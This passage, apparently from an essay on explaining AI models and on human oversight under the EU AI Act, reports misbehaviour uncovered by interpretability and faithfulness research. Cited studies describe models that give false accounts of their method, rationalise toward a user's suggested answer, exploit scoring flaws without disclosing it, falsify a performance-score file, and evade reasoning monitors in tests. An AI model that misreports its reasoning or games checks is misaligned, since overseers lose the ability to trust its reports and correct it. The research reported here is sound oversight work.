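The European Union's AI Act deals with a more everyday version of the problem. It calls certain uses of AI high-risk, including systems that select job applicants, mark exams or judge whether a person is creditworthy. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

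- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

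None of this requires an overseer to know how the model computed its answer, or even to be able to explain why a particular answer is correct. A provider could perhaps meet much of the requirement about capacities and limitations with a good record of the kind Durán and Formanek describe, if the record lists the people and conditions the tests covered. But the power to reverse an output is of little use to somebody who can't tell a good output from a bad one. The relaying clerk, for example, could have a stop button and not know when to press it. To use these powers well, an overseer needs to be more like the clerk who checks, or to have the results of somebody else's checks. She also needs enough time for the number of cases she oversees.

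These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The office manager's invoice query is not high-risk. Her list of late payers might be, if her customers were private individuals and she used it to decide who could have credit. She would then have to be able to interpret the list correctly. The Act mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid, but does not specify what she should be able to explain after using them.

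## What explanations of a model give its user

An interpretation tool of the kind the AI Act mentions could give an overseer an explanation of the subject, which is a set of reasons why an output is correct, like the steps of a proof, or an explanation of the computation, which describes what happened inside the model when it produced the output. People ask for both in the same words ("How did you get that?"), and a chatbot will answer in the same fluent prose whichever they meant.

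The office manager needs only an explanation of the subject to defend her query to a clerk. An auditor who suspects that the late-payment model rates customers with foreign surnames worse needs an explanation of the computation, because she has to know whether the surname changed the prediction, not why anyone pays late. The researchers who studied pneumonia patients needed both kinds. An explanation of the computation showed how asthma affected their network's predictions, and an explanation of the subject showed why that was dangerous. Someone who picks a meeting-room name she likes from a chatbot's suggestions needs neither.

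### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The two kinds can differ widely even for a simple sum. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for 36 + 59. It answered 95 without writing out any steps, and the researchers traced part of the computation that led to the answer.

Two calculations ran side by side. One roughly estimated the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This simplifies what the researchers found, but it shows why a rough estimate is good enough. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five still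 picks out the right one.

The researchers found the same last-digit component active in texts that contain no sums. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960. To predict that volume's year, 1995, the model has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the component does what they said it does.

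They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign of it in their trace. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them during training. Nothing in training made its explanations match its method.

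This does no harm to a pupil who wants to learn addition. The explanation of addition is correct, and she can use it on a new sum such as 47 + 38. She adds 7 and 8 to get 15, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. She could pass all of Hills's tests for understanding why 36 + 59 is 95. A true account of the model's computation would help her less, because it would not tell her how to make the estimate.

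An auditor who believed the same reply would test the wrong sums, because different methods of adding can fail on different sums. A person who carries digits sometimes forgets to, so the auditor would try sums that need a carry and might skip ones like 31 + 58, which do not. But if the model combines an estimate of the total with a last digit, a bad estimate could give 79 or 99 instead of 89. For 36 + 59, a forgotten carry or a low estimate could produce 85, but only a bad estimate would be likely to produce 105.

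Other models add in other ways. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) analyses small networks trained only on arithmetic, which do have parts that handle carrying. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Height on the staircase can record a number's size, while the direction around it can record something that repeats, such as the last digit. The models add by manipulating these helices, much as the small network for clock arithmetic adds by turning around a circle. The explanation "I carried the one" could therefore be true of one model and false of another, and a user couldn't tell which from the sentence alone.

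The researchers' explanation of how the model adds 36 and 59 is incomplete. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that people took a few hours to understand what it does capture for a prompt of a few dozen words. No user could have this done for every answer she receives.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The model gave its account of the addition after the answer, so the account could not have influenced the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be part of the computation, because the model takes in what it has already written each time it produces the next word. Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper uses the intermediate results in the same way. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to explain the computation than an account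 given afterwards, but it can still leave things out or make them up.

Anthropic's researchers compared a model's written reasoning with a trace of its internal steps on two problems. Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and the trace showed that step too. The other problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model could not easily calculate that cosine. It wrote that the value was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning arrived at that one instead. In the square root problem, it still calculated the square root of 64 correctly whatever answer they suggested.

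A user can try something similar without seeing inside the model. If the manager tells a chatbot that she thinks a customer owes £400 and it produces a calculation that ends in £400, she can open a new conversation and ask again without mentioning her guess. If the answer changes, the first calculation was probably not the reason for the first answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this idea on a larger scale in their 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had presumably affected the answer, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. In most cases it did not. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them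 earn a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time but rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning.

The absence of a factor from a model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the factor did not affect the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forbidden factor affects 20 of 100 decisions by a model that screens loan applications, and the model's reasoning mentions the factor in 6 of those 20. An auditor who reads all 100 will catch the 6. The factor also affected 14 of the remaining 94, so her reading has reduced the rate of hidden misuse only from 20% to about 15%. The 6 mentions are still useful because they show her that there is a problem and where to start looking.

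Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of the work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,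 called for an industry standard to keep written reasoning readable.

### What a model can put into words

Whether a model can report accurately on itself depends on what information is available to the part that produces the reports. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal numbers makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They then looked for these patterns while the model was working, which gave them a short list of words that the model was ready to use but might never write.

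In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" ranked high among the model's word patterns. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's whole internal representation of a concept into the part made up of these word patterns, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the word-pattern part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the rest did so in 5%. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to have almost no direct effect on what it reports.

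The model can still use information that it can't report. Gurnee and colleagues gave it text whose lines were all about the same width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in roughly the right places, which requires some record of how many characters each line holds, but no numbers appeared among the word patterns. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with ones for the sixties made it answer 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines.

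This might be why Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 but gave a false account of how. If the adding happened outside the small reportable part, the model could not report it and produced the usual schoolbook explanation instead. The July paper does not settle this, because the researchers had little success when they swapped patterns for small numbers. They suggest that the model may do such arithmetic elsewhere, or that their method may fail to find the right patterns for numbers.

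Explanations of longer sums look more promising. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a newer and larger Claude model had 21, then 42, then 49 on its list, the order the calculation requires. A model like this could perhaps report truthfully that it got 21, doubled it and added 7, and still be wrong about how it got 21. Reports of intermediate results may well be more accurate than reports of the method for each step.

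The lists can be useful to an auditor whatever the model reports. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which another Claude model had to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that held the score, and "manipulation" appeared on its list as it typed the false figures. In another example, "ERROR" appeared while a model was reading code with a bug nobody had pointed out. Neither word explains anything about the subject, so a programmer who saw "ERROR" would still have to find the bug.

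Anthropic acknowledges that the method is imperfect and can only find concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Most of the experiments used the company's own models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Neel Nanda, first author on the clock arithmetic study, independently reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### A good answer with a bad reason

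Most users will never see an explanation of how a model computed its output, and they would not need one if they could rely on the model's explanations of the subject. Those explanations can be wrong even when the output is right. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model make a series of changes to a computer system and compared the model's prediction for each change with the actual result.

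The first task was to make programs run faster by adjusting the settings of a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. The model's changes improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. The model's explanation for one program was that the changes would help the processor find data in its fast local memory more often. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the share of failed look-ups in that memory stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so the speedup must have come from something else.

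The second task was to choose settings for training a neural network, and the results were reversed. The model's reasons matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. In one case, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a recent change and recommended a standard remedy, but the network's error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori thinks the difference arises because causes are easy to observe when training a network but mostly hidden in a processor. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of options the model had (12 in one and 24 in the other). The measure also counts a reason as correct if the predicted change occurs, which can happen by luck, and each rate has an uncertainty of 10 to 15 percentage points, according to the paper. The gaps of about 30 points are probably too big to be explained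 by luck and this uncertainty, but two tasks cannot show how common such gaps are elsewhere.

A programmer who only wants a faster program can measure its speed and ignore the explanation. But if she believes the explanation and applies it to her next program, she may waste a day trying to reduce failed look-ups that weren't slowing it down.

### Better decisions or more trust

Researchers often ask people whether they trust a tool more when its output comes with an explanation. The answers are weak evidence that explanations help, because people may also trust the tool's mistakes more. A better experiment includes both right and wrong outputs and records how often people accept each.

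Even then, average results can mislead. In the following invented figures, a decision counts as correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accept | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people accept | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions per 100 if the tool is right 80 times | 70 | 76 |
| Correct decisions per 100 if the tool is right 40 times | 60 | 48 |

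With the good tool, people who see explanations make six more correct decisions, but only because they accept more of the tool's answers, both right and wrong, and most of its answers are right. They become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the tool then gets worse, or they use it for harder questions, the same explanations lead them to make twelve fewer correct decisions.

In a 2025 study, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had several hundred people answer factual questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. People relied more on its answers, right or wrong, when it gave an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Also in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read chatbots' answers to exam questions overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations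 made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors. The overestimate shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal measure of confidence.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions if they let a person verify the answer. The sudoku is an easy case. Sources help because a reader can look them up, and contradictions help because she can see them without knowing the subject. By contrast, suppose the late-payment model came with a note that it had given most weight to the size of the last invoice. The manager would learn something about the computation, but she could not use it to check whether a particular customer will pay late. The note might even make her feel that she understands the prediction, and she should distrust that feeling because of the illusion of explanatory depth.

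This account also suggests that explanations benefit users who can check them. The database administrator can check an explanation of the query against what he knows of the office. A user who knows neither the programming language nor the office's habits can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, and chatbots are very good at sounding right.

### Sullivan on learning from an opaque model

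Scientists use opaque models to learn about the world, so they often want an explanation of the phenomenon being modeled rather than of the model itself. Emily Sullivan argues in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" that link uncertainty limits scientists' understanding, not the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan contrasts two image classifiers. One sorts photographs of skin into dangerous and harmless spots. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that the look of a spot is related to cancer, so the classifier can add to what they understand even if they do not know how it weighs each feature. The other predicts from photographs of faces whether people are gay, and its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Little evidence connects the features in the photographs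 to that theory, and the classifier may be using grooming or how people pose. She argues that knowing more about how the network works would not supply the missing evidence.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply, in "The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning", that whether Sullivan's claim holds depends on what we mean by understanding. If a weak kind is enough, they think the claim is defensible but not very significant. If we mean explanatory understanding, which lets us explain why something happens, they think our poor understanding of neural networks does limit what we can understand by using them.

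Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about the stronger kind, which is close to what Hills's six abilities test. A doctor who learns from the classifier that a certain spot is dangerous, but not which of its features matter, cannot say what would have made it harmless. Sullivan is still right that explaining the model's computation would not be enough. Suppose researchers found that the late-payment model relies mostly on whether a customer has telephoned about an invoice. The manager would then have a possible reason to investigate. But customers might telephone because they are short of money, because they dispute the bill, or because the office's invoices are confusing. She would have to talk to them to find out which, since that evidence lies outside the model.

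### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess is an unusually good test of whether people can learn about a subject by studying the internals of an opaque model. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given little more than the rules. It became much stronger than any human, and since it had never studied human games, it may have discovered ideas that no human player has. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published a method for finding such ideas and teaching them to people.

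AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers in roughly the following way:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero had compared several ways to continue, and recorded the numbers for the line of play it preferred and for lines it judged worse.
2. They searched for a set of weights, *v*, such that multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives at least as high a total for the preferred line as for the worse one. In symbols, *v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse). They also required most of the weights to be zero.
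3. They treated each such *v* as a possible concept, and discarded those that resembled what they found in human games.
4. They used positions that illustrated each concept to train a weaker version of the network, and kept the concept only if that network then chose better moves in positions it had not seen.

Suppose, for example, that the numbers are (2, 0, 5) for the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) for the worse one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give totals of 5 and 1, so whatever the third number represents might be a reason to prefer the first line. A single pair of lines is very little evidence, and a real concept has to fit many pairs.

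Four leading grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the final stage than in the first.

The researchers used their knowledge of the model's computation to select good examples, and the grandmasters had to work out the chess from these for themselves, as Zagzebski thinks learners must. Nobody gave them the weights or explained the concepts in words. This avoids the problem in the 36 + 59 example, because the lesson did not depend on the model's description of its own computation.

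Four players are a very small sample. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would have risen one time in 16. A player who finds the right move half the time will often do two or three positions better or worse on a second set of twelve without having learned anything. The second set may also have been easier, although a strong player's sense of difficulty is not a reliable guide to this.

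All four players studied the concepts, so the test had no comparison group. Another four players could have studied AlphaZero's choices in randomly picked positions. If those players had improved as much, the benefit would have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, not from the search for concepts. The test also measured only whether the players chose AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could explain them or use the ideas in their own games months later.

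The players were also about as well prepared to learn as anyone could be. Like Boyd's experienced boxer, a grandmaster can relate a new idea to thousands of positions she already understands. A beginner who studied the same positions would probably remember only a few odd-looking moves.
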